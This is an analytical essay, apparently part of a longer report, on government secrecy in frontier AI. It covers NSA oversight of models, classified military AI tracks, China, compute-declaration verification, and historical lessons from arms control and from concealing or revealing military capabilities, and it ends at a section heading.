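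The NSA is now closely involved with these models. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, according to Defense One. He did not specify whether that meant using a company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. Under the June 2026 executive order, the agency also runs a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers can't opt out and may never learn their results (Breaking Defense, 2026).

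*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in early December that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The administration has also rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

In the clearest case, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, and all three have done so, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at any important findings.

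Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If they took effect, part of a commercial laboratory's research would become classified without moving to a different building or cluster. The company could still declare the training run behind a discovery, but its staff might be forbidden to mention the discovery.

The government's power over companies can also hurt its own agencies. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Almost everyone else lost access too, and the NSA had no equal substitute ready. An agency in that position has good reason to want a copy that no outside dispute can interrupt.

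The Pentagon may soon have copies of that kind. In March 2026 it was discussing having companies train military versions of their models on classified data in secure environments, according to The Decoder, which cited MIT Technology Review. Until then, models on secret networks could read classified documents but were not trained on them. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and try the method on unclassified material first. Secrets absorbed from one department could leak to users in another, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Because these would be tuned models, declarations limited to large training runs would probably leave them out.

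Some people have proposed a state-run project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how such a project might run, without recommending one.

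One legal route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control how companies distribute supplies and require them to accept national defense contracts. Full use of the act could send so many chips to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, without nationalizing any company. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. The administration has already threatened to use the act, in a February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic over contract terms.

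A single project would make a national declaration easier to compile. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report to project leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scale up compute by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. The leaders would then have much of the information a declaration needs. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to develop ways of verifying international agreements. But the government would be in a race it hoped to win, and would have much more reason than a company to hide its progress.

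In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard such a national project as unacceptably dangerous, with a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI, and prefer an internationally agreed halt. They also doubt that private development with light regulation can last, because governments would step in as AI gained strategic importance. The events of 2026 fit that forecast, but so far the government has mostly supervised the companies and bought from them rather than replacing them.

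### Are there now two separate tracks?

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that commercial AI and a classified national security track are permanently diverging. On this view, the classified track has its own data and rules, and develops abilities that outsiders can't see or measure. Grogan's main evidence is that governments took control of nuclear technology and built classified networks alongside the public internet. Grogan adds that secret work needs cleared staff, which AI companies that recruit internationally find hard to supply, and that a government holding a model's weights does not depend on the company's policies or finances.

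The argument is strongest on data and rules. The plan to train on classified material, the secret NSA tests and the dispute over contract terms all support it. Congress has also begun to legislate for AI in classified settings. Section 6603 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, summarized in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, applies intelligence agencies' AI policies to publicly available models that they host in classified environments.

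That provision, however, is about commercial models. Since Grogan wrote in March, the Pentagon has brought seven more companies' systems onto its secret networks, and the NSA has asked for all the models it can get. The commercial and classified tracks therefore start from the same base models, so they are more like versions of one technology than separate technologies.

The historical comparisons are mixed. A classified network is separate from the internet but runs on similar equipment. In the 1990s the American government tried to control advanced encryption and failed, as Reuters pointed out. Nuclear weapons fit the argument better, but they began in a government program, while AI companies did not.

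Grogan also contends that building a frontier model no longer requires an enormous training run, because developers gain more from later tuning and from letting models run longer on each answer. If so, separate tracks are more plausible, since an agency could build a formidable model on a modest budget. But the leading companies keep increasing their spending, and Grogan's claim that open-weight models have reached the frontier is too strong. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them trailed the best public closed models by about three months in early December.

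Because open-weight models trail the frontier by only three months, an agency could download one, tune it on secret data, and have a tool close to the frontier without running a large training run or involving a company that could report it. This is a more plausible route to separate classified AI than a huge secret project to build a model from scratch, and a requirement to declare large training runs would miss it.

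### What is known about China

The Chinese military also buys from civilian suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and their institutes were still prominent, but most of the organizations that won at least two contracts were firms with no reported state ownership. The published contracts show a wide supplier base, but they cover only what the military is willing to advertise, so they can't show whether a secret program has better AI.

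Chinese military researchers have also worked with models that others made. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had tuned a version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military questions. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose models are also free to download. If an army institute tunes a DeepSeek model on its own computers, DeepSeek can report only the original model.

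China's shortage of advanced chips makes it harder to run a separate frontier AI program for the military. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that the site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

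A secret cluster able to compete with the best American companies would therefore need more computing capacity than Horinger has, and would take chips that Chinese companies badly want. This is a good reason to doubt that such a cluster exists, but much weaker evidence against a smaller one, because a training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs only a fraction of the computing capacity that a frontier laboratory owns.

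The line between company and state is also less clear in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support and cooperate with intelligence work, so the government may be able to get a company's model without a public contract dispute like the one that revealed the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic. Even an accurate Chinese declaration of company training runs might not show a rival which of the models the army had.

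### What the public record cannot show

The public record shows no sign of a government frontier model, but it does not rule one out. Kosiba did not name the models that the NSA uses or say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased one. Many of the contract pages that Biddle obtained were heavily redacted, and only one of the released contracts covered deployment on a classified network. CAISI, the government's testing center, may also be disclosing less than before. *CAISI Letter* (2026), a June letter from Senator Budd's office, responded to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings from frontier model tests.

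Secret agencies have been ahead of public research before. In the early 1970s, British code-breakers invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics reinvented it a few years later, and the British government kept the earlier work secret until 1997. The discovery took a few mathematicians and left almost no physical trace. A frontier training run needs many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a comparable lead in AI would be harder to hide. However, a better training algorithm would be about as easy to hide as the British discovery, and could make a modest cluster unexpectedly powerful.

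The encryption episode is ambiguous for the same reason. The NSA might have been alarmed because the companies had overtaken it, or equally because it already knew of the weaknesses and did not want anyone else to find them.

Without access to secret files, outsiders could still watch for a shift from companies to the state:

- Congress approves the $4.2 billion, and later requests grow to tens of billions. Sums of that size would pay for a cluster that could compete with the companies.
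- The government uses the Defense Production Act to claim chips or data center capacity, or companies report long delays because a federal customer comes first.
- The clearance rules under discussion for cryptography spread to general work on making models more capable. Leading researchers then stop publishing or leave for employers they can't name.
- A contract comes to light for training a new model from scratch for government use only.
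- In China, large orders of chips go to military institutes while commercial laboratories run short.

Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation. A company may hold back a model for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with the first version of Mythos, and researchers often change jobs. Several signs together would be more convincing. The most worrying pattern would be if companies kept building data centers at the present rate while their public models stopped improving, because the computing power would then be going to something the public could not see.

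## Why can proving compliance weaken a state's security?

A government could settle most doubts about its AI work by letting rivals inspect it, but even governments that are complying with an agreement refuse, because the same evidence can help a rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses this transparency-security trade-off to explain why states keep paying for arms races when an agreed limit would leave both sides better off.

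Coe and Vaynman think that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why states fail to reach arms agreements, is incomplete, because a state can always admit more inspectors, who cost very little compared with weapons. With enough access, the other side would catch cheating at once and would not need to trust anyone. They therefore ask why states refuse that access.

### The model

The model has two states that bargain repeatedly over disputed issues. State B could arm itself, and state A could monitor B. In each round, A either takes a costly action, such as attacking B or building up its own forces, or offers B a settlement. B then decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest secretly in weapons. If an investment succeeds in that round, everyone finds out, and A has to offer B better terms from then on.

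If B stays closed, A relies on its own spies and satellites, which may miss an investment that A would be more likely to catch if B opened up. Opening up can mean admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or filing reports, so the model also covers a report-and-review agreement. But openness may improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race and worsen B's. Even voluntary reports can have this effect if A can infer more from them than B meant to disclose.

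A deal that needs B's openness must therefore meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is that A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B prefers to comply, which sets a minimum level of monitoring. The security requirement is that A must not learn so much that it would rather break the deal and use the information, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring works, even though both states would gain from a deal.

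Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring gave A no military advantage, the two states could always reach a deal, even if the monitoring was imperfect and no matter how tempting it was to cheat.

### An invented example

In this example, the numbers are invented, and a gain in the next round is worth the same as a gain now. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100 points. Without a deal, an arms race between the two states leaves A with 60 points and B with 30, and wastes the other 10. If B managed to arm secretly, it would get 80. Each round of secret work uses up 1 of B's points and has a 1 in 10 chance of success.

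Cheating for one round gives B a 10 percent chance of a 50-point improvement and uses up 1 point, so B can expect to gain 4 points. The most A can offer B for complying is the 10 points that the deal saves. Deterring B therefore requires at least a 40 percent chance that cheating ends the deal. If B succeeds, everyone finds out, which provides 10 percentage points of that chance. The other 30 must come from A catching B in the 90 percent of cases where the work fails, so A must detect at least one in three of those attempts.

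The security limit depends on what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. B would have a 1 in 10 chance of 80 points and a 9 in 10 chance of 30, for an expected 34 points after the 1-point cost. The deal has to leave B at least that much, so A can get no more than 66. If monitoring raised A's expected result from a conflict above 66, A would do better to break the deal.

Now suppose that A's satellites alone catch B 10 percent of the time. If B's weapons plant stands by itself, each extra 10 percentage points of detection might shift 1 point from B to A in a conflict. At a detection rate of 40 percent, A could expect 63 points from a conflict. The deal would hold, because 63 is below the 66-point limit and the detection rate needed to deter B rises only to about 36 percent as monitoring weakens B. If the plant is inside a military base, each extra 10 percentage points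 might shift 4 points. A would then reach the 66-point limit at a detection rate of 25 percent, which is too low to deter B, so no deal is possible.

The minimum monitoring a state would accept depends on how much its rival could gain by cheating. A state that thought one secret training run could give its rival a decisive lead would demand much closer monitoring than one that expected the rival to gain only a few months.

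In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman extend the model so that both states can arm and each can monitor the other. If the trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for either state, they can't make a deal that depends on mutual openness. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore depend on whichever state had more to lose from being watched.

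### Evidence from the interwar years and the Cold War

In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft were harder to track because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to making bombers.

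Inspections could have solved the problem. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Ministers feared that if the French saw "the bareness of the cupboard", they would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend them.

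In 1964, the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, but the proposal failed. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections it required, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them either. The SALT I agreement of 1972 instead limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count without the other side's cooperation.

Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized this would let Soviet inspectors into its own stealth and radar plants. Negotiators eventually agreed on narrower inspections, including a scanner at the gate of one Soviet missile factory. The factory made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, but the scanner could tell them apart by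 their second stages without anyone opening the canister.

These documents are good evidence that governments knew and worried about the trade-off. In 1951, the CIA wrote that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. The evidence that the trade-off decided the outcomes is weaker. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that internal Soviet records are hard to get, so their account of Soviet motives depends heavily on memoirs, public statements and American analysis. Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse. By 1987, the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had other reasons to want a treaty.

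Coe and Vaynman calculate that the rivalries they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of those arms races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their remaining case is Iraq, which obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s largely to protect its ruler.

### Where AI training clusters fit

Vaynman's later paper with Volpe, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argues instead that the missile agreements of the 1970s became possible mainly because the rockets changed, rather than because satellites improved. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and military missiles. Once it put its military missiles in silos, analysts could easily tell the two apart.

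Vaynman and Volpe use this idea to compare 24 military technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, states need more monitoring. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, an inspector checking one thing is likely to learn about many others.

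| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970. The technology itself poses few obstacles to agreement. | Warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material. States accept intrusive inspections of a narrow industry. | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since about 1970. States almost never agree on limits. |

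Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major verification problems. They expect military AI to fall there too, because its purpose is hidden in software and it will be part of so many other systems. This is a forecast from their conclusion, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies. The forecast is also about AI in general rather than the training of large models.

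Training clusters are easier to monitor than AI software. Daley places them between long-range missiles and biotechnology on this measure. A cluster of thousands of chips needs a lot of power and cooling, and the chips come from a few suppliers. But outsiders can't tell from the building whether the cluster is training a chatbot or a model for an intelligence agency.

In the reference case this matters only if the agreement exempts military work, because otherwise a state must declare every run above the threshold.

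Companies, researchers and armed forces can all use the same training cluster, so even an honest declaration about one training run could reveal something about the others.

### What a declaration would tell a rival

Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring who owns compute, meaning chips and data centers, and declaring how they use it. In their scheme, a declaration of use would include the model, its training data and its code, which are the most valuable secrets an AI company has. They propose that reviewers check this material with technology that keeps it confidential. The reference case requires much less disclosure, but a rival could still learn a lot from what is disclosed.

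| Declared fact | Why reviewers want it | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Site locations | To look for clusters missing from the list | Targets for sabotage or attack |
| Chips in stock and in use | To check that declared runs account for the computing time | Spare capacity, and how quickly the state could start a large run |
| Chip types and outages | To convert chips into compute and explain idle time | Bottlenecks and unreliable equipment |
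| Dates and sizes of runs | To have warning of new models | How often a laboratory experiments and when its next model may arrive |
| Unexplained computing time | To find undeclared runs | Which sites probably do military or intelligence work |

Suppose a declaration showed 400,000 H100-equivalents standing idle. If the chips could work together at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a week. Reviewers would want to know how many chips are idle because those chips could be used for a secret run, but a rival's military planners could use the same figure to estimate how quickly the state could respond in a crisis.

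A low number can be just as sensitive. A full inventory of China's scarce advanced chips would show Washington how well its export controls were working. Beijing would have the same kind of reason to withhold it as Britain had in the 1930s.

Baker and colleagues consider ownership much less sensitive than use. They acknowledge that a rival could use a list of data centers to choose targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They also suggest that shielding and the threat of retaliation could reduce the danger. The precedent is helpful but imperfect, because silos, unlike data centers, were built to survive an attack. But satellites can already see the largest data centers, so declaring their locations would reveal little.

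Ranking a data center's use as more sensitive than its existence fits companies better than intelligence agencies. A company does not mind people knowing that it owns a data center, but it guards what it does there. An agency may need to keep the data center's existence secret too.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley argues that AI makes this trade-off worse, because software that can spot an undeclared training run can also extract more from harmless-looking records. A rival could combine a series of compliance reports with satellite images, research papers, and data on electricity use and hiring to estimate when a laboratory will finish its next model. It could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI. A state therefore has to consider what its rival may be able to infer in the future from what it declares now.

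In Daley's account, this fear can reinforce itself. A state that worries about what its reports reveal restricts them, which leaves the other side less sure that the first state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter proof. That proof requires more access, which makes the first state worry more about spying. As a result, better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach.

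Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious events on site. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation.

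The Soviet Union argued that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage, according to Coe and Vaynman's appendix. A 1963 American government paper concluded that the Soviets mainly feared inspectors would collect information about targets. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that year banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

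The dispute supports Daley's view that politics decides how much proof is enough, but it doesn't show better monitoring making agreement harder. Daley's feedback loop remains a prediction about AI. Technical progress has also helped negotiators. The INF Treaty's factory scanner made inspections safer, and Daley mentions that scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system.

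Better spying can make declarations less risky, because a state loses nothing by declaring what its rival already knows. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, says the effect of a new technology depends on how much it improves what states can see on their own, whether the monitored state can verify what information others collect, and whether the technology makes hiding easier. AI could improve satellite analysis but also help a state disguise a computing cluster, so its overall effect is hard to predict.

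### Can technology separate the answer from the secret?

One reply to Daley is that reviewers need to learn only one narrow fact, such as whether a run exceeded the threshold. The INF scanner shows that a device can reveal one fact and hide most other details. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants any AI agreement to have it, but considers it unproven against a hostile state.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to keep everything else it learns secret, but the United States reportedly used United Nations inspections in Iraq for its own spying. Researchers have therefore looked for technical methods that rely less on trust, alongside managed access and data centers that both sides could secure.

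Several of these methods exist in early forms:

- **Confidential computing** is a security feature of some chips that lets one party run an agreed test on another's encrypted data and see only the result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. They expect current versions to be hackable.
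- **Cryptographic proofs** can show that a computer ran an AI model as claimed. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) does this more cheaply than earlier proofs but reveals some information about the model. The paper suggests ways to fix this, at some extra cost.
- **Re-running a job** lets a checker confirm that a state did the work it declared, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains. But the computer that repeats the work needs the code and data, so both sides must trust it.
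- **Traffic fingerprints**, the method proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would give reviewers raw evidence of how a cluster was used. They would still need a separate way to check that the declared work was accurate and allowed.

Daley also cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. So far, researchers have shown that parts of the problem are solvable, mostly in laboratories or with companies that want the test to succeed. Nobody has shown that these methods work between two governments trying to deceive each other.

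The INF equipment measured a physical property that experts on both sides could check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the further objection that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for agreements about what models can do, but it matters less in the reference case, because the amount of compute in a training run is a physical quantity.

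Secret programs pose a different problem, which better cryptography can't solve. A report that a company's run used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP reveals very little about its model, data or methods. But an intelligence agency may need to hide that a run happened at all, and the agreement requires the state to declare it. Encryption could hide how the agency trained the model, but if it also hid the run, the rival state would get no warning.

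## When does a state reveal, hide or exaggerate a secret capability?

A state that hides a training run cannot use the resulting model to deter a rival that has never heard of it. Governments faced the same problem with weapons long before AI. To deter an attack, a state has to convince its opponent that the losses from attacking would outweigh the gains, and the opponent can only take account of weapons that it knows or suspects the state has. But some weapons stop working once the opponent knows about them.

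*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has secretly built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks. The machine guarantees retaliation but doesn't deter an attack, because the United States doesn't know it exists.

Green and Long use the term "clandestine capability" for one that, unlike a tank or a missile, may stop working once an opponent learns about it. One of their examples is the reported American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic attack. If North Korea found the flaws the attack relies on, it could fix them. If the United States instead announced that it could disable the missiles but offered no proof, North Korea would have little reason to believe it.

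### When revealing pays

Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state's choice depends largely on whether the capability is its only way of doing a job and how quickly the opponent could respond.

| | Opponent could respond quickly | Opponent would need years |
|---|---|---|
| **The state's only way to do the job** | Hide it | Depends on the case |
| **One of several ways** | Depends on the case | Reveal it |

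According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a program in the early 1980s, called CANOPY WING, to disrupt the Soviet system for commanding nuclear forces. Washington kept quiet about it because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the targeted weakness fairly easily. But in 1983 Washington released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Releasing them carried less risk because American listeners had other sources, and the Soviet air defense forces were a powerful bureaucracy that would probably resist changing its procedures.

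Timing also matters, as Long explained in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it can reveal a secret weapon to make an opponent back down, but the opponent can then repair the weakness it exploits and return to the dispute two years later. Long thinks revealing works best in a long peacetime rivalry, when a state has time to turn the opponent's new caution into lasting political gains.

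### Hiding and then showing the hunt for Soviet submarines

The main case in *Conceal or Reveal?* is the American effort to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was good at tracking them and told almost no one. Two conditions favored secrecy. The tracking gave the United States a warning of Soviet war plans that it could not easily get elsewhere, and American officials expected the Soviet Union to make its submarines quieter if it found out.

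John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, and his accomplices still revealed the secret to the Soviet Union, though not to the public. According to Long, the Soviet navy then changed its whole approach, building missiles with a much longer range and keeping the submarines that carried them near home, where it could protect them. The United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

By the 1980s American officials had become confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quiet submarines even if it knew why it needed them. Navy leaders began to discuss publicly, including in testimony to Congress, their ability to hunt Soviet submarines. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial power that was too high to climb.

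The two periods fit the theory well, but they do not prove that the publicity changed Soviet behavior. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, attributes the move to home waters partly to better missile technology and a long-standing Soviet preference for defense. The switch from silence to publicity was also less sudden than it sounds. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, which covers 1970 to 1985, notes that American officials had often said Moscow expected attacks on its missile submarines.

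A state can show what a weapon can do while hiding how it does it, as Holmes recommends. Green and Long think the United States managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let Moscow learn that the technology worked but fed it misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that states can also disclose selectively to waste a rival's money, because a rival that half understands a new weapon may spend heavily on the wrong defense.

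Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective. Holmes warns that crews who never practice with a secret system may use it badly, and that the system may not work at all. Green and Long describe classified war games in which few players had clearance to know the details of secret weapons, so officials had to trust that the weapons existed and would work. Even Pentagon officials with access to all of the department's programs may not know about those of the intelligence agencies. Very few people can therefore compare all of a government's secrets and judge which to reveal.

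### Why a weak state may prefer doubt

Some states neither reveal nor fully hide what they have. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, a small power may try to build advanced weapons. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and a big power decides whether to attack.

B does not know whether A's leader is a dove who would never attack, a hawk who would attack even if B were armed, or an opportunist who would attack only if B were probably unarmed. A does not know whether B's leader is reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists, and no inspection can determine this.

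In an invented example, half of A's possible leaders are doves, a quarter are hawks and a quarter are opportunists. B would lose 100 points in an attack, but weapons would let it win back 90 of them. A weapons program uses up 21 points and works half the time.

If inspections always reveal what B has, an unarmed B faces a 50 percent chance of attack and expects to lose 50 points. An armed B risks attack only from hawks and expects to lose 2.5, so being armed improves B's expected outcome by 47.5 points. Because the program works half the time, B expects to gain 23.75 points from it. B starts the program because that gain is larger than the 21 points B gives up to run it.

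If B admits no inspectors, A can't see B's weapons, so they can't change A's decision and help B only if an attack comes. If the chance of attack is about 47 percent, being armed is worth 42 points to B. A program that works half the time is then worth 21 points, exactly its cost, so B gains nothing on average by starting one. With one set of figures for A's costs and a 1 in 10 chance that B's leader is reckless, B's chance of ending up armed falls from 50 percent to about 19 percent.

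An armed state B may choose not to show its weapons, because state A might take the display as a sign that B's leader is reckless and attack for that reason. A therefore can't always treat B's refusal to show them as a sign of weakness, since armed and unarmed states can have the same reason to stay silent.

Ambiguity about B's weapons helps both states only up to a point. Some opportunists will attack an armed B by mistake, which hurts everyone. If weapons are cheap enough, B builds them whether or not anyone can see them, so doubt only makes A more likely to attack by mistake.

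Baliga and Sjöström also consider what happens if A can first send B a message. Opportunists have the most to gain from inspections, because the results would change what they do. In one outcome of the model, it is the opportunists who demand inspections, and B responds by arming. A weak state could also respond to pressure for a full AI declaration by arming.

A state with two enemies has an even better reason to be vague. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one enemy inclined to attack if the country is weak and another inclined to strike first if the country is becoming strong, so clear evidence either way would encourage one of them to attack.

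### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq was in roughly this position. Saddam Hussein saw Iran as the enemy most likely to exploit weakness, while the United States and the United Nations would not lift economic sanctions until Iraq showed that it had given up its weapons of mass destruction.

After the 2003 invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to find out what weapons of mass destruction Iraq had possessed. The group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Duelfer's *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*. It found no evidence that Iraq held stocks in 2003, though it could not rule out some of no military significance. *Regime Strategic Intent* concluded that Iraq's capability had essentially ended in 1991 and that Saddam wanted to end the sanctions before rebuilding the weapons.

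Saddam believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and that Iran hesitated because the United Nations had not reached a firm conclusion about Iraq's weapons. He compared inspections to a blow to a warrior's wrist, which can disable a strong arm. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account in which Saddam told close colleagues that Iraq had no such weapons, then refused to remove the doubt abroad for fear of encouraging an attack.

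The doubt extended to Iraq's own government. Before December 2002, Saddam told his generals to do their jobs and leave the rest to a leader who had "something in his hand". When he told them Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, morale fell sharply. Just before the war, he again hinted at a secret weapon, apparently meaning a popular uprising against the invaders. The minister in charge of military industry could not understand why President Bush was so certain that Iraq had the weapons, and began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something.

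Late in 2002 Saddam ordered officials to cooperate completely, and Iraq filed a long declaration. United Nations inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left in March 2003. By then the United States and its allies had judged the cooperation too little and too late. Iraq had given others reasons to distrust its denials for years, so an accurate denial looked much like the earlier false ones.

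The evidence that Saddam deliberately left doubt about his weapons is substantial but not decisive. It comes largely from prisoners who feared prosecution, and one of his closest associates said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. Saddam also obstructed inspectors for his own safety. According to a former senior official, he refused them entry to a party headquarters in 1998 because they might have located him for American bombers. This refusal fits better with Coe and Vaynman's account, in which Iraq feared that Washington would use inspections to help overthrow the government.

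Both motives may have been present at once, and foreign governments could not easily tell them apart. A ruler would have restricted access and given incomplete answers whether he was hiding weapons, bluffing or afraid.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Saddam Hussein mostly let others assume he had weapons of mass destruction when he did not. In the 1950s the Soviet Union went further and encouraged Americans to believe it had forces that it lacked.

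At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Soviet pilots flew a group of new long-range bombers past spectators, then reportedly circled out of sight and flew past again. American observers thought they had seen many more aircraft than existed. Analysts combined such sightings with guesses about factory output and concluded that the Soviet Union was building bombers quickly. Politicians in Washington warned of a "bomber gap", and in 1956 Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget.

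A similar fear about missiles followed. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

| Soviet force | American forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
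|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, about 1960 | Up to 800 | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1961 to 1962 | As many as 500 | About half a dozen launch pads in 1961, and a few dozen missiles by the end of 1962 |

The forecasts were estimates of what Soviet industry could do if it tried, but some readers treated them as predictions of what it would do. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, usually gave the highest figures. Soviet secrecy made those figures difficult to refute, so it contributed to the exaggeration but was not the only cause.

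Better intelligence eventually corrected American overestimates of Soviet bombers and missiles. U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, found far fewer bombers than expected. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the American estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The following month Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, said publicly that the United States could strike back after a Soviet surprise attack with at least as large a force as the Soviet Union could use in that attack.

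The bluff brought Moscow some prestige and worried Americans for a few years. It also strengthened the case in Washington for a buildup that ended with 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. The United States had begun both programs in the 1950s and had other reasons to continue them, so historians can't say how much smaller the force would have been without the scare. But a state that exaggerates to discourage a rival may instead persuade it to build more.

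Appearances can mislead even when no one lies. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships carried their guns and missiles in plain view on deck, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull, so the American ships looked weaker although they were better.

### Applying this to AI

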